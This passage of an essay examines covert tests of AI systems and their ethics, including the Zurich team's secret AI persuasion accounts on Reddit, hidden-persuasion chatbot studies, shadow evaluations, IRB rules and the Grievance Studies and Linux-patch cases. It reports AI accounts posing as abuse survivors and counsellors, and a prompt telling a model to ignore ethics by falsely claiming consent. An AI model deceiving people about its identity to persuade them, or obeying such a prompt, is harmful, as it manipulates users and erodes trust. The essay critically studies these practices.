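Claude probably did very little harm to its human rivals. PicoCTF reserved its prizes for pupils at American schools, so Claude could not win one, though it pushed every team below it down a place in the global ranking. Hack The Box's organisers offered prize money to attract AI teams, and another AI team won the $750 for the best of them. Claude solved nothing at PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier, so it did not take anyone's place in the DEF CON final.

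Claude's entry in the CCDC could have had more serious consequences. In 2026 the top two teams at the regional final went on to the national one, which matters to students who have trained for a year. If the 2025 final worked the same way, Claude's sixth place did not affect who qualified. But Anthropic could not have been sure of that beforehand, and if Claude had finished second, the organisers would have had to decide whether to send the third-placed students instead. The obvious precaution is to agree before the contest that the AI's result will not count towards prizes or qualification.

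Cicero took a title from a human player. Some of its 40 games were part of a 21-player tournament, which it won. The runner-up had finished ahead of every other human but did not know it until Meta revealed that Cicero was an AI. Losing an online league title is a small harm, but Meta could have avoided it by entering Cicero only in ordinary games, and would still have learned how well it played.

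Eldagsen's rivals had the most to lose, because his category had a single winner, who received camera equipment and a place in a London exhibition. Accounts differ on whether another photographer later got the award. Fstoppers found a shortlist for the category but no winner, while Woman & Home reports that the organisers chose a new winner and replaced Eldagsen's picture with one by Max Vere-Hodge. Even a replacement winner would have missed the announcement and probably most of the publicity.

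Eldagsen could have prevented this. The organisers shortlisted his image in January and asked him for details about it. The shortlisting already showed that an AI image could get through their selection. If he had told them then, they could have chosen another winner before announcing the result, although far fewer people would have heard of his test. When he refused the prize, he generously asked the organisers to donate it to a photography festival in Odesa, but this did not help the photographer who would otherwise have won.

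## Whether consent would spoil the evidence

Meta hid Cicero's identity because people might have played differently against a known machine. Defenders of covert tests similarly say that reviewers and examiners behave naturally only if they don't know about the test. Research on how well AI persuades people is useful for checking this claim because it includes both people who knew they were in an experiment and people who did not.

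### The University of Zurich's secret experiment on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Direct replies must challenge some part of the post. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards its author a "delta", which leaves a public record of successful persuasion.

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly joined in using AI-run accounts. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas. The researchers later disclosed 34 accounts.

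*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a short summary of the study, describes the method. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three approaches. In the generic approach, language models saw only the post. In the personalised one, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third used a model trained further on comments that had won deltas. In each case, the system wrote 16 replies, an AI judge picked the best in a knockout tournament, and the winner usually appeared within about 15 minutes. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

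That check let through comments from accounts posing as a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of the Black Lives Matter movement, and a worker at a domestic violence shelter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The Decoder mentions another that claimed to have been a surrogate mother and argued against a ban on paid surrogacy. The researchers also lied to the model that guessed people's personal details. Their prompt said that the users had given informed consent, so it should "not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns".

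### The reported advantage over human users

Posters awarded a delta to 18.0% of the personalised comments, 16.8% of the generic ones and 9.0% of those from the specially trained model. The rate for human users was 2.7%. The researchers therefore reported that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. Personalising comments by guessing users' ethnicity and politics was the most intrusive part of the experiment, and it made no detectable difference.

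The AI's advantage may have been smaller than reported. The AI had commented on 1,061 posts when the researchers wrote their summary, but they analysed only 478 because they discarded posts that had since disappeared. If posters who had changed their minds were less likely to delete their posts, this inflated the AI's success rate. The summary does not say whether the human figure also leaves out deleted posts. As a rough check, dividing all 137 deltas by all 1,783 comments gives 7.7%, still nearly three times the human rate.

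The human comparison was also undemanding, because it included every direct reply, even hasty ones, whereas the AI posted the best of 16 drafts. However, the AI's personalised version also had a higher success rate than 98% of the forum's experts (frequent users who had already earned at least 30 deltas), and the generic version beat 96%.

Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, object that the experiment did not control for trolls or other bots, so the AI may sometimes have been persuading another AI. Nobody can rule this out, but it would explain the result only if many of the posters were bots that awarded deltas more readily to the researchers' accounts than to people.

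A more serious problem is that the AI was free to lie. It could invent whatever experience suited its argument, such as having been a surrogate mother, while the people it was compared with presumably drew mostly on their own lives. The experiment was therefore a realistic test of what a propagandist could do with AI, but a poor measure of whether AI argues better than people.

After the experiment became public, Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release the comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to classify 1,532 of them, from 33 accounts. The writer claimed an identity, such as a profession or personal history, in 43% of these comments, and referred to the identity of the person addressed or of a group in 46%. Two-thirds of the comments did at least one of these. About 65% appealed to first-hand experience, which an AI doesn't have, and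 75% cited an outside authority such as a law or a study.

Jaidka and Ahmed contrast this with earlier research on the same forum, in which most human comments made no claim to authority. The difference is striking, although they did not compare AI and human comments from the same discussions. They also found disagreement in 93% of the AI comments, but this is less informative because the forum requires direct replies to disagree. The released archive does not show which approach produced each comment, and they did not test whether comments with invented identities won more deltas, so we still don't know how much of the AI's success came from lying.

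### The complaint and the decision not to publish

A university ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024, as one of four studies in a project on using AI to reduce political polarisation. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers did not follow it. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, but they told nobody there until they had finished collecting data. The researchers nevertheless state in their summary that the committee had approved the study.

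The researchers wrote to the moderators in March 2025. They apologised for breaking the rules but said that the subject was important enough to justify doing so and that disclosing the AI "would have rendered the study unfeasible". The CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*, replied that they would have refused permission if anyone had asked. They filed a complaint asking the university to apologise publicly, conduct an internal review, commit to researchers getting moderators' permission in future, and prevent publication. They also objected that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments in the original plan to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

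The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews. But it told the moderators that the risks were minimal, that the project had produced important insights, and that suppressing them would be disproportionate. It also said the committee had no legal power to stop publication.

On 26 April the moderators told the forum's users what had happened. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", as Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reported. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't.

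Two days later Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and wrote that Reddit was preparing formal legal demands. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* then quoted the university as saying that the researchers had themselves decided not to publish. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reported that the researchers had apologised again by late May.

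So the public has a brief summary of an unfinished experiment and an archive of comments with no record of which method produced them. The researchers lost much of their evidence because of the secrecy.

Their defence also fails to separate the decision not to label the comments as AI work from the decision not to tell the moderators about the experiment. Labels would probably have changed how people responded, which is a scientific reason to leave them off. That reason does not apply to telling the moderators, whose refusal would have prevented the study on that forum but would not have made people behave unnaturally. One moderator told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first, but would not accept the manipulation of members.

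OpenAI had already used r/changemyview without deceiving its members. It took existing discussions from the forum and asked recruited testers to evaluate replies to them. This method can test whether people find an AI's arguments persuasive, but not whether an AI could pass unnoticed in a live discussion.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that had a hidden aim

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the political scientists Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested hidden persuasion on people who had agreed to take part in a study. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use an AI chatbot that the team had built. The participants knew that they might encounter persuasive information, but not that some versions of the chatbot had secret instructions.

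The participants first spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot. The team then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For 1,422 people, the chatbot had instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, but only briefly and at most once per conversation. The other 1,738 had an ordinary chatbot. At the end of the eight weeks, 632 of these were also due to have a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

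Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. One open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also treated answers to one of their questions, about a $1,500 monthly payment, as votes in a referendum. Hidden persuasion shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

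The participants' consent is a poor explanation for the tiny effect of hidden persuasion. People in the open conversation had given the same consent, and many of them changed their minds even though they could tell the chatbot was trying to persuade them. In an earlier part of the study, the team paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, and for some of them the chatbot had hidden instructions to present social media favourably. Those participants' views shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Hidden persuasion could therefore change these people's views, provided that the subject came up.

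The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the hidden-persuasion group had encountered it, so the team added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, 40% never saw a mention. When the chatbot brought up basic income, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Velez and colleagues estimate that hidden persuasion moved even the people who received it by only about 0.07 standard deviations.

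### Comparing the two experiments

The two studies can't show that AI is much more persuasive when people don't know about the experiment, because they differ in almost everything else. The Reddit users had chosen a subject, asked strangers to challenge them on it, and received a full argument, typically of more than 200 words. Velez's participants were planning trips or looking things up when the chatbot added a sentence or two about a policy they hadn't mentioned.

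The two teams also hid different things. The Zurich researchers concealed that an AI was writing, while Velez's participants knew they were using an AI but not what it was trying to do. The Zurich team counted deltas, which are public awards for single arguments, and compared the AI's rate with that of human commenters. Velez and colleagues surveyed people privately about their views and compared them with users of an ordinary chatbot. Measuring the effect of notice would require an experiment that gave notice to some people and not others, with everything else the same.

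*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the Zurich team's main question. In four experiments with 6,923 people, the researchers randomly assigned participants to chat with either an AI or a human persuader. Compared with a chat about something neutral, ordinary people moved participants' views on British policy by 4.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the AI moved them by about 12.9. The AI also beat 56 elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for them, by 4.6 points. In a separate test, it raised more than three times as much real money for charity as professional fundraisers did.

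The AI was thus 2.7 times as persuasive as ordinary people in an experiment that did not require infiltrating a forum. This figure is lower than most of the Zurich team's ratios, but the two studies used different scales. Both support the claim that AI can out-argue most people in writing.

Because Hackenburg and colleagues controlled the conversations, they could also investigate why the AI had an advantage. When they limited it to the length and speed of human messages, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. Length may have helped the AI accounts on Reddit too, but the Zurich experiment can't show whether it did.

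Telling participants more does not necessarily protect them. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned that what they read might be inaccurate. Before participants left, the researchers corrected any false claims they had heard.

Labelling a comment as AI-written can change how people respond to it, though. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) posted comments on YouTube from an account that openly described itself as an AI fact-checker. YouTube removed many of the first comments, perhaps because they contained links or were labelled as a bot's. Some people argued with the account or agreed with it, but one user replied "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis and left. Researchers who want to know how people respond to an argument they think a human wrote can't label it as AI-written,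 but they can still tell participants that they are in a study.

### Shadow evaluations

Most covert demonstrations of AI are meant to show how good its work is, and a tester can measure that without deceiving anyone. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* introduces a method called a shadow evaluation. Researchers who have finished a paper but not yet made it public give their research question to an AI. The AI tries to answer it without seeing their work, and they grade its paper as they would a conference submission.

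The first two shadow evaluations used papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model learned from. The AI agent, built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The papers' authors rejected both of its attempts.

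The agent's logs revealed much more than an acceptance or rejection letter would have. The agent did all the engineering itself, including running hundreds of experiments. But it abandoned its most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and weak tests, and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Its own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agent usually responded by adding caveats to its claims when it should have reconsidered its approach. Another agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the two questions.

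Researchers who have spent months on a question for an unpublished paper can spot mistakes in an AI's paper on the same question that a conference reviewer with a few hours would miss. Because their answer isn't public, the AI can't look it up. But the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own solutions. They had also co-written the evaluation, which makes an outside check more important. The team published the reviews and invited other experts to judge the AI's work, though it held back one of the two AI papers and its detailed logs while the original was still unpublished.

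Two questions are too few to measure how often an AI succeeds, and Anthropic has since released stronger models than Opus 4.8. But the method is easy to repeat if researchers are willing to share unpublished work. It can show whether an AI's answer satisfies the people who know a question best, but not whether an ordinary reviewer would accept the paper, which matters more to a journal editor worried about a flood of such submissions.

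The graders' bias would be easier to measure if they also received an attempt by another group of human researchers, with neither attempt labeled. But that group would have to spend months on a question that others had already answered.

### Blind graders and open entry

An easier way to deal with bias is to give graders a mixture of AI and human papers. For *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026), ten experts in medical AI rated five papers by an AI system and 15 human papers from three conferences. The team removed the original layout of the human papers so that it would not reveal their source.

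Blind grading can show how graders rate AI work against human work when they don't know which is which. Knowing about the test distorts the result less than it would with a single paper, because a suspicious grader will mark every paper more harshly, including the human ones. The comparison remains fair as long as the grader can't tell them apart. Five AI papers is a small sample, though, and graders who see only the text can miss invented data, just as reviewers do.

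Testers can pay such graders, which answers the complaint about free labour. Alexander Doria's proposal implied a rate of $1,200 for three reviews of a paper, so 20 papers would cost $24,000, a substantial sum for a university group but very little for an AI company. The company would mainly lose the prestige of a conference's name, which is not evidence about its system.

Blind graders differ from real gatekeepers in that nothing depends on their verdict, whereas a reviewer who recommends a weak paper may see it published. Testers need real submissions to learn what gatekeepers do when their decisions have consequences, and an authorised blind test can provide them.

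An open entry works well where opinion hardly affects the score, as in the capture-the-flag contests that Claude entered. It works less well for a literary prize, where labeling the work as AI-written may lower its score. But a jury's dislike of machines is also relevant if the question is whether AI authors could succeed in that contest.

### Work that a computer can check

Some results can be shown to be correct without relying on anyone's opinion. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company published the proof together with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI didn't need to submit the proof to reviewers who didn't know an AI had produced it. The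 Lean file is stronger evidence than a journal's acceptance letter would have been, because other people can run it themselves.

Even after a computer has checked a proof, people still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the problem they care about, and judge whether the result matters. On the same day OpenAI released another computer-checked proof, about the mathematical foundations of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Five outside experts accepted the proof in November, but in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) they objected that the earlier human work it relied on had not been properly credited. A proof checker cannot detect that problem. It also cannot show how much people helped the AI, which is one more reason to publish the logs.

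Most of the work in covert demonstrations cannot be checked this way. A program can be run and a proof verified, but no such test exists for a novel, a psychology essay or a decision about which experiment is worth doing. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* makes a similar point about AI research, much of which consists of choosing hypotheses and recognising when an approach has failed.

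### Whether an unprepared gatekeeper notices

These alternatives leave one question that still seems to require surprise, which is whether a busy reviewer would notice AI work unprompted. Grading sessions and open entries can't answer it, because their reviewers have agreed to look for AI work.

The Zurich experiment provides some evidence on this. According to its summary, no user ever raised a concern that AI might have written the comments. Reddit itself, however, removed 21 of the 34 accounts, and Lee said its systems had detected many of them. The order of events is not entirely clear, but the moderators say the list they received from the researchers already included accounts that Reddit had removed. Reddit may have caught them for suspicious behaviour without realising they were using AI. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that Reddit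 has since improved its detection tools.

Even here a tester should start with people who know they are looking for AI work. If they can't tell it from human work, unwarned people probably can't either, and a secret test would add almost nothing. Max Weiss's volunteers did no better than chance at spotting his fake comments, even though he had told them to look. If warned judges succeed, a secret test becomes informative, because it can show whether people would also succeed without the warning. The tester also has to count false alarms, since warned people may accuse human authors too.

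When a test requires surprise, only the people whose attention it measures need to be surprised. The University of Reading did not tell its markers about the test, but their superiors had approved it. The reviewers of the AI Scientist's papers knew that a few submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. Reddit could have authorised a test of its own detection software without telling the staff who ran it.

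A warning given weeks earlier may also leave much of the surprise intact. Velez's participants had read at the start that they might encounter persuasive information. Those whose chatbot had the secret instructions later agreed slightly more than the others that it was trying to persuade them, by 0.13 points on a five-point scale. Most of them had seen very few persuasive messages, so they had little to notice, and people given no warning might have noticed even less. But the warning clearly did not make them very vigilant. A journal that told its reviewers each January to expect a test paper sometime that year could probably still use one in September to learn how they normally read submissions.

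## What research-ethics rules and the law allow

A researcher at an American university usually can't decide alone to test reviewers without telling them. Under the Common Rule, the federal policy on human subjects, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve research on people before it starts, unless an exemption applies. *Lesson 2*, a training course from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), lists the questions in order: whether the activity is research, whether it involves human subjects, and whether it is exempt. If the study needs approval, the board also decides whether the researchers need consent.

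Suppose that the team with the battery paper works at a university that follows these rules.

### Whether a secret submission is research

Under the Common Rule, research is a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". HHS expects such an investigation to have a question or hypothesis and a plan for collecting and analysing data. A team that sends 20 AI-written papers and 20 human-written ones to a range of journals has both, so it needs approval. Approval may not be required for a team that sends one paper to one journal for publicity, because it may have no hypothesis or plan for analysis.

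Universities can define research differently from HHS. HHS does not treat publication as decisive, because people publish many things that do not meet its definition of research. But when Portland State University reviews work on human subjects, it counts any findings meant for an audience outside the research setting as research. The battery team's announcement could be enough to make its work research under that standard.

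The Common Rule does not cover journalism that focuses directly on the particular people it collects information about, according to HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). A journalism professor investigating whether one editor takes bribes doesn't need a review board's approval. A professor who sends fake papers to hundreds of journals, as Bohannon did, would have more trouble using this exclusion, because the conclusions would be about publishing in general.

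A university can also check its own procedures without treating the check as research. The head of Reading's ethics committee classed the secret exam test as quality assurance, which makes sense for a university that marks its own exams. But the psychologists then published the results as evidence about assessment well beyond Reading, and an American review board might have called that research. The term "quality assurance" fits the battery team's work even less well, because the journal had not asked anyone to check its quality.

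### Whether the reviewer is a human subject

A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information, for instance by communicating with them. HHS explains "about whom" with a study of newborns. If researchers ask mothers only how their babies behave, only the babies are subjects. If they ask what the mothers think of the behaviour, the mothers are subjects too.

The battery team could argue that its reviewers, like the mothers in the first case, were not the subjects of the research, because the team was studying the quality of the paper. Only a team that is testing the AI can make this argument. Once the team reports that the reviewers failed to notice an AI author, it has published information about the reviewers.

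Reviewers of the same paper often disagree, so even a plain score reveals something about the person who gave it. An ethics board could reasonably treat the reviewers as subjects in either kind of test, though the case for doing so is much clearer when the tester is studying the reviewers themselves.

The reviewers could count as human subjects even though they were anonymous. Under the federal definition, a researcher who obtains information about people by interacting with them is studying human subjects, even without learning their names. Identity matters only in the definition's other branch, which covers private records and similar material.

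None of the exemptions fits well. The closest covers brief, harmless interventions with adults, such as asking them to solve puzzles, but only if they agree beforehand. If the study will deceive participants about its nature or purpose, researchers must first tell them that they will be misled or left unaware, and get their agreement. Reviewers who don't know about the test haven't agreed to take part or to be deceived. The exemption also excludes anything that the researcher has reason to think people will find embarrassing, which rules out most hoaxes.

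The reviewers at the AI Scientist's workshop were notified and could opt out, but the organisers took silence as agreement. This probably would not meet the exemption's terms, but the team obtained approval from a Canadian university's board anyway.

### When a board can waive consent

The current rule has five conditions for a waiver of consent, one more than Oregon State University lists. The additional condition is that a study using identifiable private information must be impracticable without the identifying details. The battery team could easily avoid this condition by not recording who its reviewers were.

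The risk to subjects must be minimal, meaning no greater than the risks of daily life or routine examinations. Reviewers regularly read worthless papers, so a wasted day probably meets this standard. The risk of embarrassment depends on what the team publishes. If it names the journal, colleagues can identify the editor, and a newspaper story about a machine fooling that editor isn't an ordinary risk of the job. A board could require the team to keep the journal anonymous, but this would also remove much of the publicity.

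The research must also be impracticable without the waiver. Defenders of covert tests care about this condition most, and many tests would not meet it. A team that only wants to know how good its system is can pay blind graders. Full disclosure would ruin a test of what busy reviewers notice, but the board can approve an altered form of consent that omits some of the usual information, such as when a test paper will arrive.

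A waiver of consent must not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. A board can ask whether the team will break a specific promise made to reviewers, for example by publishing confidential reports word for word. It can't read the rule as giving people a right to be asked in every case, because then it could never grant a waiver.

Finally, the researchers must give the subjects further information afterwards, whenever appropriate. The battery team does not know who its reviewers are, so the editor would have to pass on a letter. The team could arrange this on the day of the decision, well before any press release.

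A board must also consider the quality of the evidence. The HHS text requires it to find that the risks are reasonable in relation to the importance of the knowledge the study is likely to produce. One acceptance without control submissions produces very little knowledge. The board could fairly refuse the battery team's plan for that reason, even if the worst harm to anyone were a wasted day. It could then approve a larger test, even though that would take more of reviewers' time.

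### Professional codes in the United States and Canada

The American Psychological Association's ethics code is stricter about deception than the Common Rule. Standard 8.07 allows psychologists to deceive participants only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective non-deceptive method is feasible. It forbids deceiving people about research that is likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. Psychologists must explain the deception as early as they can, and no later than the end of data collection, and must let participants withdraw their data.

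The duty to let reviewers withdraw could be awkward for a covert submission. If a paper has three reviewers and one withdraws, the tester loses a third of the evidence and perhaps the only favourable report. The AI Scientist's team accepted a milder loss when it left one reviewer's report unpublished.

Canada's Tri-Council Policy Statement applies at institutions funded by the three federal research agencies. Its conditions for deceptive research resemble the American ones. The study must pose only minimal risk, be unlikely to harm participants' welfare, and address a question it could not properly answer if researchers asked for full consent first. Where possible, researchers must debrief participants afterwards and let them withdraw their data.

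The Canadian policy also allows researchers to study a company, government or other institution critically without its permission. The institution's objections should not by themselves stop a board from approving the study. This conflicts with the view that a covert test is acceptable only when the organisers agree. The rule protects criticism of the organisation, but the people who work there still have their own claim to consent. A Canadian board could therefore approve a test that a journal's publisher would dislike, while requiring some protection for the journal's reviewers.

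### Portland State and the Grievance Studies hoaxes

Only one of the three people who wrote the Grievance Studies papers worked at a university. Peter Boghossian was an assistant professor of philosophy at Portland State, which began looking into the project within days of its exposure in October 2018.

Boghossian's co-authors, James Lindsay and Helen Pluckrose, quote the university's letters in *Academic Freedom or Social Justice* (Areo, 2019). The IRB met on 14 December and decided that the project was research on human subjects, namely the "journal editors and reviewers". A week later Mark McLellan, the vice-president for research, told him that doing such research without an approved protocol was "a clear violation of the policies of your employer".

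A separate committee examined whether he had fabricated data. In November it reached a unanimous preliminary finding that the dog-park paper was a clear example of fabrication, and it recommended a fuller investigation. According to TheBlaze, the university cleared him of fabrication, falsification and plagiarism in its final letter, in July 2019, but upheld the human-subjects violation.

The July letter barred Boghossian from sponsored research and from research on human subjects. The College Fix's *Portland State bans professor from research for getting ‘grievance studies’ hoaxes published* reports that he had not taken the training McLellan had ordered that winter. The ban would end if he completed the training and met with the official in charge of research administration, but he could lose his job if he did more research before then. He resigned in September 2021 and accused the university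 of persecuting him for criticizing it, according to Duke Law's *Peter Boghossian, Portland State University*.

#### The defence

Lindsay and Pluckrose argue in Areo that nobody can audit people who know about the audit. Here they confuse an ethics board's approval with the subjects' consent. A board can approve a study and waive consent because telling people would ruin it. Lindsay and Pluckrose also argue that rules against fabrication exist to catch researchers who want to advance their careers with false data and never intend to reveal the truth. This argument is good, and may help explain why the charge of fabrication failed.

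Pluckrose writes that the hoaxers could not know whether an ethics board would have approved the project and kept it confidential, or would have demanded consent and so defeated its purpose. The second outcome was a real risk, particularly for Boghossian, whose own university taught the subjects he wanted to expose. But every researcher who proposes deception takes the same risk, and Boghossian never found out what the board would have decided.

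Jeffrey Flier, a former dean of Harvard Medical School, asked experts on human research whether Boghossian's hoax had needed approval from a review board. Most thought that it had, and that most boards would have approved it and waived consent (Flier, 2019, *An exposé of lax publishing standards is not research misconduct*). Flier considered the violation inadvertent and minor. He thought the university should do no more than point out the error and, if Boghossian planned further research, require training.

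#### Scholars on each side

Several famous academics thought the university should drop the case. Alan Sokal, whose own hoax had inspired the project, wrote to McLellan that Boghossian should face no disciplinary action, according to PSU Vanguard's *Research misconduct findings for hoax articles prompt disciplinary review*. Steven Pinker and Richard Dawkins also supported Boghossian.

Wilson (2019) defended Boghossian on the Academe blog, though he did not like the project. He thought the hoaxers were eager to violate other people's academic freedom but were still entitled to their own, and that critics should answer Boghossian's ideas instead of punishing him. A reply on the blog shared Wilson's worry that ethics boards overreach and cited a 2012 report by the American Association of University Professors, which held that minimal-risk research should not need the boards' approval.

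Ashley (2019), in *Even an academic hoax needs ethics approval*, found these defences concerning and thought the hoaxers would have made a stronger point by going through an ethics board. The journalist Jesse Singal compared the case with how universities usually handle such matters. Willamette Week's *Embattled PSU Professor's Case Fits Into Larger Debate About Research Ethics* (2019) quotes him as finding "very little evidence of a witch hunt" in the investigation itself.

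The board's ruling follows the federal definitions fairly closely. The hoaxers drew general conclusions about whole fields, and their evidence included what editors and reviewers wrote to them. Lindsay and Pluckrose thanked the board, somewhat sarcastically, for officially recognising their project as research. They also object that Portland State's guidelines excluded the reviewers because they were anonymous. Even if they did, the objection does not apply to the editors, whose names the hoaxers knew.

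Both sides overstate the ruling, which shows that Boghossian should have asked a review board for approval but leaves open whether the deception was justified. A board might have approved the project if the hoaxers had agreed to withdraw each paper before publication and not to name the journals. They published four papers and named the journals, so a board might not have approved the project as they ran it.

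### Flawed patches for Linux

The University of Minnesota reached the opposite conclusion about a similar test. In 2020 some of its researchers tested whether someone could slip harmful changes into the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Volunteers and company employees propose changes, called patches, and experienced developers called maintainers decide which to accept. The researchers sent the maintainers a few patches that looked useful but contained deliberate flaws. They later said they had warned the maintainers before any flawed patch became part of the kernel.

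The University of Minnesota's IRB decided that submitting bad patches to open-source projects was not human research. The researchers had presented the work as a study of how these projects check code. But a maintainer who accepts a bad patch shows how carefully he or she reads, just as an editor does by accepting a hoax paper. If the editors in the Portland State case were human subjects, the maintainers seem to have been too.

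Sen and colleagues note that the researchers did not inform the maintainers or get proper approval first. The kernel developers were angry when they found out. In April 2021, more patches from the same research group made Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior developers, suspect another experiment, and he banned contributions from the whole university. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper, which the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer-security conference, had already accepted.

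The board had decided only whether a set of federal rules applied, but authors and reviewers can easily mistake such a decision for ethical approval. Security conferences have since done more checking of their own. The IEEE symposium set up a research ethics committee for its 2022 meeting to examine papers that raised concerns.

The maintainers had reason to complain about more than wasted time, because a flaw that slipped through could have reached millions of computers whose owners had no part in the study. An employer in an audit study faces no comparable risk, and a reviewer of the battery paper would face one only if somebody built the battery.

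### A secret Reddit study with ethics approval

In April 2025, the month the University of Zurich's persuasion experiment became public, another team began a covert experiment on Reddit, with approval from the London School of Economics. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) describes how automated accounts gave users small awards for recent posts or comments. Each award came with a line of praise or a statement that the user had won a lottery. Some accounts announced that they were bots, while others posed as people.

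The team wanted natural reactions, so it did not ask users for consent. It describes its approach as "a mild form of deception". The accounts presented as human were automated, and the team assigned their praise at random, so a user could read that someone admired their moral integrity regardless of what they had written.

This deception is much milder than the Zurich team's invented personal histories. Oda and colleagues left out forums about politics and mental health, and used filters to avoid posts on sensitive subjects. They also decided against collecting more data once the awards appeared to bring no benefit. In some of their comparisons, lottery awards from a bot seemed to make people post less afterwards, but they made so many comparisons that this could be chance.

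Their plan for debriefing was less convincing. They judged private messages pointless because users would hardly remember the award. Instead, they planned to post a public notice on Reddit upon publication, describing the study and listing the accounts. Many of the roughly 2,200 people who received an award would probably never see it. The notice would also miss the deadline in the American psychologists' code, since data collection ended in January 2026, although that code did not bind a team in London. A private message would have taken little effort, and users who had forgotten the award could have ignored it.

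The ethics statement covers consent, deception and the team's technical access to Reddit, but not permission from the forums' moderators. Reddit had stopped letting outside software give awards automatically, so the team used a program that clicked through the website as a person would. About six months into the study, Reddit hid two of the "human" accounts from other users. Ethics approval did not give the team a right to use the site in this way. The experiment shows that a study can meet a university's requirements without being acceptable to the people who run the site.

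### Who and what the rules leave out

The Common Rule applies to research that a participating federal agency conducts or supports. Many universities extend it to all research by their staff, but a company that pays for its own tests usually doesn't have to follow it. Autoscience and Intology did not need an ethics board's approval to send papers to ICLR workshops, nor did Boris Eldagsen to enter a photography contest. Boghossian, Lindsay and Pluckrose did the same things, but only Boghossian, who worked at a university, faced an inquiry.

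These rules put the heaviest duties on the people with the least to gain. A professor who wants to run a controlled test may wait months for approval, while a company can submit a paper without waiting and use its acceptance to attract investors. A journal could close part of this gap by requiring anyone who tests it to show approval from an independent ethics board, even when the law doesn't require it.

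Even where an ethics committee exists, it may be unable to stop a study, as Zurich's was. Sen and colleagues point out that review boards like the American ones are far less common in other parts of the world, where professional associations often provide guidance instead.

Boards also concentrate on the risks to individual subjects. Under the main test in the HHS text, they compare the risks to subjects with the benefits to them and the value of the knowledge. An author who loses a conference place to an AI paper is not a subject, and neither is a Reddit user who stops trusting strangers after reading about an experiment. Under the same text, boards should not count the possible long-term effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy.

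Other ethical frameworks also consider risks to people outside the study. Medical researchers who deliberately infect volunteers have to plan for the risk that the infection spreads to other people, and Sen and colleagues want social researchers to consider similar risks. The Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of principles for computer research, also extends protection to people who are affected by a system but never joined the study. Xiao and colleagues build on the report and would allow deception in computer-security research only if no less deceptive method would work, the study's value warrants it, and bystanders face little or no harm. The Minnesota researchers would have had difficulty showing that their patches met the condition on bystanders, and the battery team would have had difficulty showing that no less deceptive method would have worked for its paper.

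### The terms of journals, contests and platforms

A tester who has an ethics board's approval, or doesn't need it, may still break an agreement with the gatekeeper. The battery team broke one when it answered "no" to the journal's question about AI. Autoscience and Intology seem to have been in a better position, at least if the workshops had not asked about AI.

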